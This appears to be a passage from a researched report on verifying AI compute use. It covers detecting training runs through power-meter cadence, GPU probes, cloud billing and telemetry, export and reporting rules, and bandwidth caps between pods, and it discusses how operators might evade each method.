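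Other accounts describe shallower dips. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) models a drop of about 30%, with computing taking up 55% to 80% of each cycle. The depth depends partly on software, because chips that keep computing while they exchange gradients spend less time waiting.

The rhythm, or iteration cadence, repeats once per training step. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, assume 0.5 to 1.5 cycles per second. Some real jobs are slower. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites measurements of large H100 jobs whose power swings repeated at intervals from one second to tens of seconds.

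### Why inference tends to average out

A single inference server's power draw is also uneven. *From Servers to Sites* (Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal, 2026) reports that a GPU draws 80% to 90% of its rated power while processing a prompt and 40% to 60% while generating the answer, then falls toward idle when it has no requests. But servers receive requests at different times, so one server's peak often coincides with another's dip.

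Wilkins and colleagues measured individual servers and used the results to simulate a day at a 240-server site, based on real demand recorded by Microsoft. The coefficient of variation of power draw (the standard deviation divided by the mean) fell from 0.583 for one server to 0.127 for the site. If the servers had been independent, it would have fallen to 0.583 ÷ √240, or about 0.04. Most of the remaining variation was the daily rise and fall in demand, which is far too slow to look like a training cadence.

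Power swings that happen in step across machines grow in proportion to the number of machines, N, while unrelated swings grow only in proportion to √N. Going from 100 machines to 10,000 therefore makes the synchronized swing from training 100 times as large, but the unrelated fluctuations from inference only ten times as large. This difference shrinks if inference requests arrive in waves, as they may when AI agents trigger bursts of further requests.

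In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) observed the training half of this rule on a small scale. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 2 to 16 servers with four H100s each, reading the power ten times a second from sensors in the chips. The standard deviation of the total power rose in proportion to the number of servers. The same happened when they trained an image generator, but its widest swings, between about 12 and 48 kilowatts on 16 servers, came mainly when the software paused training to test the model. A proportional rise is therefore evidence that the servers acted together, but not of a one-second cadence.

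### Finding the cadence with one meter

Kimpson and colleagues studied whether a verifier could detect a large training run using a single meter on a facility's power supply. They had no recordings from a real facility, so they simulated one. One main workload accounted for 90% of the peak AI power, and four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. The detector had to determine whether the main workload was the inference service the operator had declared or an undeclared training run.

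The researchers followed Ko and Zhu's model to simulate training, but also let the cadence drift. They added this because every step waits for the slowest GPU, so an overheating chip or a congested link can slow a whole job for seconds to hours.

They had to build their own model of inference power draw. It combines a steady load at half of peak power, random fluctuations between 0.1 and 4 hertz (Hz, or cycles per second), a slower variation from uneven use of a model's experts, and short pulses as prompts arrive. They made the simulated load deliberately noisy by treating the whole service as one instance, so that fluctuations could not cancel out across instances. At the frequencies that matter, this load fluctuated more than training did, but the fluctuations were not concentrated at any one frequency.

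The detector cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each. For every frame, it calculates how strongly the power fluctuates at each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz. The result is a spectrogram, a grid with time on one axis and frequency on the other. The detector then compares each value with the median for its frame:

L = ln(strength at this frequency ÷ median strength in this frame).

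This step prevents a general rise in fluctuations from looking like a rhythm.

A perfectly steady cadence would appear as a straight bright line across the spectrogram. Since real cadences drift, the detector searches for a path that can bend, with one frequency per frame, and gives each path the score

V = (sum of L along the path − total number of frequency steps moved) ÷ number of frames.

A path that averages L = 2 and moves ten steps over 36 frames scores (72 − 10) ÷ 36, or about 1.7. Random noise also produces bright points, but a path has to jump between them, and each jump lowers its score.

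There are 23³⁶ possible paths, too many to check one by one. The Viterbi algorithm finds the best path exactly in about 18,500 comparisons by working through the frames in order and keeping only the best path ending at each frequency. Engineers have also used it to follow drifting tones in sonar.

The researchers set the alarm threshold at about 0.91, the score that only 1% of simulated windows without the main training run exceeded. They tested the tracker on 200 training windows at each of several amounts of drift. It detected 100% of them with up to 0.4 Hz of drift, 99% at 0.8 Hz and 96% at 1.5 Hz. They estimated that an ideal test would have detected at most four percentage points more. A simpler test for a peak at one fixed frequency detected 98% of windows without drift but only 23% with 0.4 Hz of drift.

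A 1% false-alarm rate is too high for continuous monitoring, because a day has 288 five-minute windows and a compliant site would set off about three false alarms a day. The researchers therefore also combined evidence across windows. For each window, they calculated p, roughly the share of 5,000 windows without training that scored at least as high, and converted it into a factor of 1 ÷ (2√p). The monitor multiplies these factors and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. A window that scores higher than all 5,000 has a factor of about 35, so two such windows are enough, and an obvious training run could trigger the alarm within ten minutes. In 2,000 simulated days without the main training run, the combined test raised three false alarms.

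### What the meter must be able to do

The tracker needs at least two readings per second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Detection fell to 33% with one reading per second. It fell to 32% when each reading averaged a full second of power, because that average cancels out the peak and dip of a one-second cycle.

A meter that takes two readings per second can faithfully record only rhythms up to 1 Hz. Faster rhythms show up at a false, lower frequency, where the tracker can still detect them. Many instruments filter out fast rhythms to prevent this, and a meter with a sharp filter would need about 3.4 readings per second to cover the whole search band.

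An unfiltered slow meter can make a fast oscillation look like a slow one. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026) describes an oscillation of 14.7 to 14.8 Hz that lasted about two hours in a part of Virginia with many data centers. The owner of the facility responsible traced it to backup power equipment. A meter taking two unfiltered readings per second would show that oscillation at 0.7 to 0.8 Hz, in the middle of the search band. Averaging each reading over half a second would remove most of it, and a faster meter would show its true frequency.

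The wiring between the chips and the meter can also reduce detection. In simulations, detection fell to between 45% and 63% when the wiring suppressed at least 90% of the power swing at 1.0 to 1.2 Hz. Suppressing half of the swing made almost no difference.

### What the simulations leave open

The detection rates depend on how closely the simulated site resembles a real one. Ko and Zhu based their training model on published measurements and found that it broadly agreed with public power records. They could not check it numerically because facility data are proprietary. Nobody has compared the inference model with measured power. The threshold depends on that model, so if real inference is more rhythmic than simulated, the false-alarm rate will exceed 1%. A verifier would have to reset the threshold using recordings from periods when it knew the site was running no training.

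Some inference is likely to be more rhythmic. Machines that only read prompts under steady load, or that process a large batch of stored requests, may repeat the same computation and data transfer in a regular cycle. Programs unrelated to AI may do the same. The hardware can also produce a rhythm. On a single A100, Kimpson and colleagues found a component at 0.31 to 0.45 Hz that came from the card's power management. They suggest keeping a list of each facility's known rhythms, as physicists do for gravitational-wave instruments, but compiling it would require access to the site's hardware.

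The search band also leaves out some ordinary training. Llama 3.1 405B's 6.2-second steps correspond to 0.16 Hz, about half the lowest frequency in the band. Weaker multiples of that frequency would fall inside the band, but the simulations don't show whether the tracker would find them. A 16-second frame contains fewer than three of Llama's steps, so a verifier could use longer frames to extend the band downward. Training in which groups of chips rarely synchronize, as in DiLoCo, would need separate tests.

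A detected cadence also doesn't show how large a run is. If an agreement allows fine-tuning or small training runs, their cadences could trigger the alarm too, and the verifier would need other evidence to tell whether the operator had broken the rules.

### Records from real sites

The best published sign that a regular cycle in a data center's power draw can reach the grid comes from Dominion, a utility in Virginia. Cheerla reports that about a year of Dominion's grid measurements contained a data-center load cycle of roughly 0.40 Hz, or once every 2.5 seconds, which engineers at first mistook for a stability problem. Cheerla discusses the cycle as an effect of synchronized AI training but doesn't identify the jobs behind it. The A100's power management also produces fluctuations in this frequency range, but those from thousands of separately controlled cards should largely cancel out,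 so a synchronized workload is the likelier explanation.

Dominion used synchrophasors, grid instruments that typically report 30 or 60 readings per second, far more than the tracker needs. The US Department of Energy describes a report that favors combining them with detailed waveform recordings to monitor oscillations from large loads. A verifier could also use such equipment. Under a treaty, though, the utility might answer to the same government as the data center's operator, in which case the verifier would need its own meter.

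Ordinary electricity records are much too slow to show a one-second cadence. Computer Weekly's *Data dive* examined half-hourly data for 96 British data centers from January 2023 to April 2026. Each half-hourly figure averages 1,800 one-second cycles, so the cadence disappears. The figures can show longer changes, such as a new hall filling with servers, and the article links several of these to AI. It suggests that spikes in late 2024 were probably large training runs, and that a jagged rise from November 2025 came from training on new NVIDIA chips. As supporting evidence, it cites a 16 MW cluster that the cloud company Nebius opened in Surrey that month.

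The opening date is good evidence that new machines were drawing power, but customers could have been using them for inference. The data also show each site's power use as a share of its booked capacity, so the ratio falls when an operator books more, even if consumption stays the same. Computer Weekly attributes other changes in the data to summer heat, newly activated capacity, and operators drawing power to avoid losing unused grid connections.

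Readings once a minute might not separate training from inference much better. Vercellino and colleagues used their server measurements to simulate a 10 MW site for training and fine-tuning and a 1 MW site for inference. Both drew more power during the day because people submitted more jobs and requests then. With 60% of servers in use on average, peak power was 1.54 times the mean at the training site and 1.52 times at the inference site. But the training site handled about 7,600 small jobs a day. A single frontier run lasting for weeks would probably draw steadier power, but so would an inference site with enough demand to stay full.

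### Measurements closer to the chip

A probe on a single GPU can pick up details that never reach the facility's meter. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* reports 930 five-second recordings from one H200, at 10 million readings per second. They cover 25 non-AI workloads and 17 openly available language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each model running inference and three forms of training. A classifier trained on some of the models and tested on the others separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy.

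The classifier and the facility-level tracker rely on different signals. A GPU training alone has no others to exchange gradients with, so its power draw lacks the deep communication dip. Kimpson and colleagues measured a single A100 drawing about 370 watts, and the cadence changed that by only a few watts. The H200 probe instead detects the optimizer updating the weights. Memory speed limits this update more than arithmetic speed does, so the chip draws less power and the current has a distinctive pattern.

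Most of the useful signal lies below 20,000 Hz, and keeping only one reading in 256 barely reduced accuracy. Even that reduced rate is far too fast for a facility meter, because server power supplies spread any change in a site's draw over about 50 milliseconds. The probe does not directly register changes slower than 34 Hz, so it could not record a one-second cadence as a facility meter would.

This approach requires examples of training, and a classifier fitted to one chip may not work on another. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests an alternative that learns only what the operator's declared work looks like and flags everything else. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current on one H200 running a small language model. The detector learned from recordings of the GPU processing prompts, generating answers and sitting idle. It then monitored the current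 in five-second windows and raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows did not resemble those recordings.

The monitor caught all 188 episodes of undeclared training in the test, which lasted from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, with a median delay of 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The result depends heavily on the reference recordings. When they left out idle time, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the GPU was idle, so a verifier would have noticed the mistake at once. In another test, the detector had learned only from answer-writing, but Kimpson set its threshold using idle time as well. Idle time was so unfamiliar to the detector that its scores raised the threshold above those for training. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms. A verifier can catch this kind of failure by running some known training and checking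 that the alarm goes off.

A large site would have too many GPUs to put a probe on each one, but a verifier could sample them. If a training run uses a tenth of the site's GPUs, 50 randomly placed probes have a 99.5% chance of covering at least one GPU in the run, provided the operator doesn't know where the probes are. At one false alarm per probe every 8.8 hours, the 50 probes would produce almost six false alarms an hour, though that rate is very uncertain because it is based on a single alarm. The verifier could reduce false alarms by acting only when several probes raised an alarm together.

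Deliberate disguise can lower detection rates both at the facility meter and at the chip, but it usually costs the operator computing power.

### Power smoothing and the position of the meter

Operators also have a legitimate reason to remove the signal. Large, regular swings can damage equipment and destabilize the grid, and utilities have begun to limit them. Southern Company, a utility in the southeastern United States, allows a facility's power to swing by no more than 10 MW at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 Hz, according to Cheerla. The 50,000-GPU job in *EasyRider*'s example swings by 28 MW and would probably exceed that limit without smoothing. At a one-gigawatt site, a 10 MW swing is 1% of the total, compared with a drop of about 30% in the simulated training runs. A tracker might still find it if the rest of the site's load were steady enough.

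Smoothing a one-second cycle takes a lot of power but little stored energy. If the computing and communication phases each last half a second, a battery that flattens a 28 MW swing has to deliver 14 MW and then absorb 14 MW, but it stores only about 2 kilowatt-hours per cycle. Smoothing this way doesn't slow training. Its main drawbacks are the need for electronics that can handle the full swing, wear from constant charging and discharging, and the energy lost in each cycle.

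*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, considers smoothing power draw in software, in GPU hardware and in data-center equipment. The closer to the chip the smoothing happens, the closer to the chip a meter has to be to detect the original power swings.

| Where the smoothing happens | Where a meter can still record the cadence |
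|---|---|
| Battery for the whole site or a row of racks | Between the battery and the racks, or on the battery itself |
| Power supply inside each rack | Inside the rack, between that power supply and the servers |
| Inside the GPU | Possibly nowhere outside the chip |

A meter on the battery works because the battery has to charge and discharge at the training cadence to cancel it. A verifier who measures both the site's total power and the flow through the battery can also reconstruct the original load. A site meter alone would not be enough if the smoothing happens at the rack level. *EasyRider* shows that a rack's power can fall suddenly by 80% while the load on the grid changes only gradually, over tens of seconds. The verifier would then have to place meters inside racks, which is more intrusive, but a sample of racks could be enough because a synchronized run has the same cadence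 in every rack it uses.

Smoothing inside the GPU is the hardest to get around. NVIDIA has built controls into its GB200 chips that limit how fast power rises or falls, set a minimum power level, and delay the drop when work stops. With these controls on, the GPU draws steadier power, so even a probe on its supply cable would record a weaker cadence. The faster pattern of the optimizer update might still be detectable, but both single-GPU studies used H200s, so their results don't show whether it would be.

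## What a cloud provider can tell from its own records

A cloud provider bills its customers for machines and time, so it has exact records of computing capacity that outsiders can only estimate. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed that governments use these records to enforce rules on AI, much as they use banks to detect money laundering. Providers would protect the models on their machines, keep records, check what customers report and cut off those who break the rules. The proposal builds on a 2023 argument by two of the group, Egan and Heim. As *Beyond Training* (2026) recounts, they wanted the US government to make providers verify the identity of customers who develop advanced AI, as banks must under "know your customer" rules.

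### Records that providers already keep

Heim and colleagues interviewed large and small commercial providers and found that many already collect most of the records in the table below for billing, maintenance and tuning. None of these records requires reading a customer's code or data.

| Record | What suggests large-scale training | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of accelerators and length of rental | Thousands of adjacent chips for weeks | A large inference service |
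| Network requested | A fast back-end network across the whole group | Serving a model whose experts sit on many servers |
| Switch counters | Heavy traffic linking all the servers | Expert traffic or cached context |
| Internet traffic | Very little during the job | Inference on stored requests |
| Accelerator utilization | High and steady for weeks | A service with enough demand to stay full |
| Memory in use | Nearly full and steady | Cached context for many users |
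| Power draw | Regular dips across many servers | Inference in large, regular batches |

The provider's systems record the number of chips, the rental period and the network, so these details are hard for a customer to falsify. A customer can change the technical readings by running its software differently, but Heim and colleagues expect most such changes to waste computing power.

Switch counters show the provider how much data is moving, which an inspector can't learn from a cable map. Serving can move as much data between servers as training, so the total matters less than whether the traffic stays within small groups of servers or runs among all of them.

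Internet traffic is useful mainly for its pattern, not its volume. An inference facility with 16,384 accelerators, each handling 10,000 tokens per second, would exchange only about 330 megabytes of text per second with users. But that traffic would be spread across many separate requests and vary with demand, whereas a training run can go for days with little outside traffic once its data is in place.

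Number formats are a poor guide to whether a facility is doing training or inference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that developers have trained large models with 8-bit numbers, which people often associate with inference. Changes to the weights in memory are a more promising sign, according to the report, because training rewrites the weights constantly and inference does not change them. Ordinary memory readings show only how much memory is in use, so detecting those changes would take new tools, which the report estimated in 2025 would take up to three years to develop.

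### A ceiling on what a customer could have trained

Rental records also limit how large a training run could have been. The number of operations a customer can perform is

N × F × t × u,

where N is the number of accelerators, F is their peak speed, t is the rental time in seconds and u is the fraction of peak speed they achieve. Heim and colleagues call this the theoretical compute budget.

One estimate is that a customer would need about 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% of peak speed to reach a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. With the H100's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations per second, the same duration and utilization give about 38,000. Both figures assume typical efficiency. To calculate the most computing a customer could have done, the provider has to assume the chips ran at full peak speed and use the 8-bit peak, which is twice as high. On that basis, a customer with fewer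 than about 6,500 H100s for 90 days could not have reached the threshold on those machines, whatever software it ran.

Heim and colleagues recommend recording the rate of computing as well as the total. A developer could do part of a training run with one provider and finish it with another, keeping its total at each below the threshold, but its rate of use would still be high enough to stand out.

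Above the ceiling, the formula cannot distinguish one large run from several small ones or from a large inference service. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest that providers ask customers with enough capacity what they plan to do, compare the answer with the technical readings, and investigate when the two don't match or the readings are unclear.

### Recognizing training from chip readings

Heim and colleagues cited earlier research in which classifiers reached 95% accuracy at telling ten AI model designs apart, using data from more than 3,000 jobs on an MIT computing cluster. They doubted that such results would carry over to commercial clouds, where software and hardware vary more.

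In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari tested whether they could tell if a GPU was training a model from nine measurements that NVIDIA GPUs report through standard management software. The measurements were how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and data sent and received over the connection to the host computer. They took one reading per second, which does not noticeably slow the job.

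The researchers recorded 1,404 runs, totaling about 117 GPU-hours, on nine GPU models ranging from a laptop chip to the B200. The runs covered 93 training workloads, 40 inference workloads and 19 non-AI workloads, such as cryptocurrency mining and video rendering (the paper's table lists 16 of the 19). The researchers had disguised 59 of the training workloads.

Their software turned each 30-second window of readings into 166 features, including average power, how much it varied and whether it followed a regular cycle. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then classified the window as training or not. It was 98.2% accurate on runs that were not used to build it, correctly identifying 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagging 3.1% of the others. Accuracy fell sharply on the hardest disguised workloads.

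A threshold on a single measurement would have worked much worse. In a separate test on an H100, 101 of 286 configurations that involved no training, including some that were processing prompts, did about as much arithmetic per byte of memory traffic as training does. To distinguish these cases from training, the classifier needs to track how the readings change over time.

The classifier also needs training examples from several kinds of chip. It was at least 99% accurate on the ninth GPU model after being trained on the other eight, but its accuracy on data-center chips often fell below 50% when it was trained on a single consumer GPU.

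All the tests used single servers with at most eight GPUs, and none involved a service answering many users at once. This is a serious gap for a cloud provider because the classifier identifies inference partly by idle time and frequent changes in activity, and a busy service may have little of either. Rahman and Tajdari expect training across many servers to remain distinctive because the servers must communicate so much, but they have not tested this.

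### Measurements when the host is not trusted

The classifier depends on accurate readings. A customer who controls the whole machine could forge them, and so could a provider that wanted to mislead a regulator. External power meters avoid this problem if the verifier controls them.

In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) looked for measurements that would work even if neither the host computer nor the GPU could be trusted. In their approach, a verifier sends the GPU a puzzle, checks the answer and times the response. Some puzzles require many parallel guesses, while others require a long chain of steps or large matrix multiplications. A GPU that is busy with other work takes longer to answer.

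In a test on an NVIDIA T4, an older inference chip, running a small language model that used about 2 gigabytes of memory moderately slowed the answers to one type of puzzle, and a larger model using about 9 gigabytes slowed them more.

Another test checks whether the GPU's memory is free. The verifier fills part of it with random data and, at unpredictable times, requests a calculation that needs all the data. If the operator has moved the data elsewhere to make room for a model, the GPU has to fetch it over a slower connection and returns the result late.

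These tests could help check a claim that certain GPUs are idle. They do not show what a busy GPU is doing, because training and inference both occupy its processors and memory. Monfared and colleagues describe the measurements as rough indicators, not proof. Running the puzzles repeatedly also uses power and computing time that the operator could otherwise sell.

### Why most alerts could be false

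Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alerts if large training runs are rare. Suppose a provider handles 100,000 jobs, of which 100 are large training runs. Its classifier catches all 100 but also wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,900 jobs, which is 999 false alerts. About 91% of its 1,099 alerts are therefore false.

The provider can avoid most false flags by first using its billing records to rule out jobs that are too small or too short to be large training runs. Suppose only 1,000 jobs remain, including all 100 of the real training runs. If the classifier still wrongly flags 1% of other jobs, it will flag nine of the remaining 900.

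| Jobs the classifier examines | Rate of false alarms | False alerts | Real runs caught | Share of alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 | 1% | 999 | 100 | 91% |
| All 100,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Largest 1,000 | 1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Largest 1,000 | 10% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

In this example, filtering by size helps more than making the classifier ten times as reliable. The last row matters because large jobs may be harder to classify than small ones. Many of the 900 would be inference services that keep thousands of chips busy, and these resemble training more than a student's short experiment does. Still, 190 alerts are few enough for the provider to call each customer before telling a regulator. Heim and colleagues worry especially about reports to regulators and suggest that even a 5% error rate might be too high.

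Rahman and Tajdari measured a 3.1% false-alarm rate for 30-second windows, not whole jobs. To judge a whole job, the monitor has to combine evidence from many windows, as with a facility's power meter, for example by calculating the share that resemble training. This works well if the errors are scattered, but some inference jobs may resemble training the whole time, and adding more windows would not correct those errors.

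### Customers whose records reveal less

Customers who rent whole buildings are the hardest to monitor from a provider's own records. Filtering by size does not help, because a site with 100,000 accelerators is large enough for training even if its tenant only runs inference. If the owner supplies only the building, power and cooling, it may have no readings from the chips or switches.

Companies that run their own data centers have no independent provider to check them. Heim and colleagues add that a provider that has invested in a customer's success may have reason to help that customer hide a training run. They mention Microsoft's ties to OpenAI and Amazon's to Anthropic, and suggest outside inspections and whistleblower protections in such cases.

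A developer could also divide a run among several providers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that billing records cover only one provider at a time and that classifiers become less accurate when a run is spread out. Heim and colleagues think a well-chosen threshold would make dividing a run impractical. If the next generation of models needs ten times as much computing as the threshold allows, a developer would need more than ten providers to stay below it at each one. That argument is weaker for models only slightly above the threshold, because two providers could be enough. Providers could compare records to find divided runs, but they would be sharing commercially sensitive information with competitors.

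In a bare-metal service, the customer rents the physical server and is responsible for all its software. The provider may lose the readings from inside the server, but it still controls the network and knows the size and length of the rental. It also keeps its rental records when the customer uses confidential computing, which encrypts data even while the chips are processing it. Heim and colleagues suggest that this technology could eventually let customers prove facts about a job, such as how much computing it used, without revealing the model or data.

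Privacy objections depend on which records a government wants. Rental periods and chip temperatures reveal little about a customer's data, although Heim and colleagues caution that detailed technical readings might expose some of it. In *Compute Monitoring*, Lu (2025) warns of First and Fourth Amendment problems in the United States if monitoring requires access to encrypted data or forces providers to build a way to decrypt it. According to *Beyond Training*, privacy is a bigger problem for inference, because monitoring individual requests would reveal how people use a model. Identity checks are also easier for a few large training customers than for the huge number of automated requests an inference service receives.

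### What governments require of providers

US policy has moved away from asking providers to report training runs. In October 2023, Executive Order 14110 called for American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Department of Commerce published a proposed rule to implement this on January 29, 2024 (Rapa and Evans, *U.S. Department of Commerce Publishes Proposed Rule*). The rule would have required providers to collect foreign customers' names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses, according to the National Law Review. It would also have required them to identify each customer's beneficial owners, which the Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* defines as people who own at least 25% of the customer or exercise substantial control over it. The government rescinded the executive order in January 2025, which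 removed the requirement behind the proposal's AI reporting provisions.

Heim and colleagues describe an EU directive under which data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment report their energy use, incoming and outgoing data traffic, and amount of data processed. These totals cover whole sites rather than individual customers, so they could help confirm that a large site exists but would not identify a customer's training run.

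In June 2026, two members of the US Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act. It would let providers report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Department of Commerce, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

A stricter rule took effect on November 19, 2026. US export controls had long restricted sales of advanced chips, but since 2009 the government had held that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires a license to supply advanced chips to overseas data centers that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centers must investigate who owns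 and controls their customers. Those already serving such companies have 90 days to obtain a license.

The rule's threshold depends on computing capacity, regardless of the type of work. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. At 40% of their 16-bit peak speed, that many chips would take about four years to perform the operations used to train Llama 3.1 405B. The rule therefore covers many customers who could not train a frontier model in a reasonable time, as well as those who rent chips only for inference.

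A provider can check such a limit from its rental records, without classifying any jobs, by adding up the capacity a customer uses across linked data centers, meaning sites networked to work as one. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers. To rely on that exemption, a provider would need to know what its customer's chips are computing.

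## Rules and limits based on link speed

Some rules have applied to chips or clusters based on their link speed as well as their computing capacity. Researchers have since proposed slowing some of a data center's links so that it could serve models but not train a large one.

### Link speed in export and reporting rules

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales to China of chips, including NVIDIA's A100, that met two conditions. The chip had to score at least 4,800 on a measure much like total processing performance, on which an H100 scores about 15,800. It also had to be able to exchange at least 600 GB/s with other chips, adding up both directions and all connections.

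NVIDIA then made the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market. They did AI arithmetic as fast as the A100 and H100, but their scale-up links ran at 400 GB/s instead of 600 and 900 GB/s respectively, so the rule did not cover them. Slower scale-up links hamper tensor parallelism but not the exchange of gradients between servers, and DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s.

In October 2023, the Bureau dropped the link-speed condition and relied on processing performance, both in total and relative to the chip's area. The new rule covered the A800 and H800, the fast chips with slower links that Chinese buyers could get under the first rule. NVIDIA's next chip for China, the H20, stayed under the limits with about 15% of an H100's 16-bit speed but kept the full 900 GB/s links. This combination makes the H20 better suited to generating answers than to training.

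Executive Order 14110, also from October 2023, used link speed as a criterion for whole clusters. Companies had to report any cluster that was in a single data center, had networking of over 100 Gb/s, and could perform 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training. The order did not specify a number format, so the threshold equals about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit peak speed or about half as many at 8-bit. Meta's 24,000-GPU cluster, which trained Llama 3.1 405B, would have been well below the threshold in either format. A group of smaller sites training one model together would also have been below it, because the order counted each data center separately. But a company would have had to report a 110,000-GPU site that only served users if the site had an ordinary back-end network.

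In September 2024, the Department of Commerce proposed a reporting rule that kept the figure of 10²⁰ but raised the networking threshold to 300 Gb/s. The proposal no longer required the machines to be in one data center, so it could have covered campuses used together for training. The rule was not yet final when the government revoked the order in January 2025.

Neither definition specified whether the threshold applied to each link or to a GPU's links combined. In the networks that OpenAI and Microsoft have used to train frontier models, each GPU's 800 Gb/s connection splits into eight links of 100 Gb/s. Such a cluster exceeds both thresholds if the regulator adds up each GPU's links, but neither if the regulator counts each link separately.

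The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets a far lower threshold, requiring monitoring of any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the total bandwidth between their servers exceeds 25 Gb/s, or if their owner has networked them to work together. Three servers in one building with eight H100s each would therefore require monitoring, whatever the speed of the links between them.

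Link speed matters in this draft only for chips in different places. Scher and colleagues chose 25 Gb/s because it is high enough to exclude ordinary people's computers, since internet connections outside data centers are slower, but low enough to hinder training across several small clusters. At 40% of their 16-bit peak, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, the most the draft allows for any training run. Several clusters of that size could finish sooner by cooperating over connections slower than 25 Gb/s. The third condition covers that case, but an inspector would need evidence of the cooperation, and link speed would not provide it.

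All these rules treat fast links as a sign that many chips can work as one machine, but none of them uses link speed to tell whether that machine is training a model or serving one. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would have to establish this first once they were monitoring a cluster.

### Slow links between pods

An interconnect limit would make that task easier by restricting what the machine can do. The idea comes from Kulp and colleagues (2024), who suggested manufacturing chips in a "fixed set", a small group with fast links to each other that the owner could not easily connect to other chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adapts the idea to chips already in use. An operator would divide a data center into pods of about 128 chips, with links of over 400 Gb/s inside each pod but only about 1 Mb/s to anything outside it.

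The report bases the lower figure on Llama 3.1 405B. Each 128-GPU copy of the model exchanged 131 GB/s of gradients in training but would need only 85 KB/s for text when serving. The report assumes that a developer trying to cheat could compress the gradients a hundredfold and exchange them a hundredth as often, so each copy would need about 13.1 MB/s. A limit of 125 KB/s (1 Mb/s) would still make training take about 100 times as long, while leaving enough bandwidth for text.

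The developer might instead use pipeline parallelism to split one very deep model among 128 pods, which would exchange only each token's internal values and their gradients. With a model designed to keep those values small, the limit would allow 12.5 tokens per second, or 1,250 if the developer could compress the exchanged data a hundredfold. By comparison, Meta's run processed about 2.6 million tokens per second.

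The limit is already too tight for inference, however. At the faster serving speed that Sarbakysh and Moskvin assume, a 128-chip pod would need about 2.6 MB/s, or 20 times the limit. The report gives 1 Mb/s only as an illustration and says negotiators would adjust the limit to each pod's declared work. Operators could also compress text well below two bytes per token.

Inspectors could check such a limit without seeing any code, weights or data. The report proposes network equipment with a physical switch between a slow and a fast setting. Inspectors could monitor the switch with cameras and unannounced visits, but they would also have to look for hidden connections. A 500 Mb/s link, about the speed of a 5G phone, would be 500 times the limit, and researchers have trained models with a billion weights over links of that speed. The report therefore suggests enclosing each pod in a Faraday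 cage, which blocks radio signals.

The report estimates that such equipment would take less than two years to develop. Because the limit depends on equipment outside the chips, governments could loosen it if large training runs became safe. However, a government that left the agreement could remove it just as easily. A limit built into the chips, as in a fixed set, would be harder to remove.

### An experiment with four GPUs

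In July 2026, Sarbakysh and Moskvin built a small working version using two servers, each with two A100s, joined by a 100 Gb/s Ethernet link. Every 15 seconds, a program on each server reported that server's traffic to a database, which could raise an alarm.

When the servers jointly trained Llama 3.1 8B or a small mixture-of-experts model, they exchanged 2 to 3 GB/s. Text inference averaged about 10 KB/s, and image generation peaked at around 700 KB/s. Based on these results, the researchers proposed a cap of 1 MB/s, eight times the 1 Mb/s in the earlier example.

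Part of the gap comes from the experiment's setup. The language model used for inference fit on one server, so only prompts and answers crossed the link. In training, the software split the model's weights across both servers and had to gather them again at every step, which added traffic on top of the gradients. The experiment did not include the cases most likely to narrow the gap, such as serving a model whose experts are spread across many servers.

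The researchers also tried to evade the alarm by training with DiLoCo, and had each server train separately for 500 steps between exchanges. Total traffic fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but each exchange still caused a burst of 150 to 200 MB/s, which set off the alarm.

A more careful operator could spread each exchange over a longer time. At two bytes per weight, a full set of updates for an 8-billion-weight model is 16 gigabytes, which would take about four and a half hours to send at just under 1 MB/s. The researchers also used an alarm for more than 2 gigabytes in an hour, and staying within that limit would lengthen the exchange to eight hours. An operator who waited that long would trigger neither alarm, so the experiment is better evidence that the cap slows training than that an alarm would reveal it.

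Alarms also depend on how often the monitor takes readings. If it takes one every 15 seconds, a short burst can fall between readings and show up only in the hourly total. A device that enforces the cap avoids this problem by blocking the burst.

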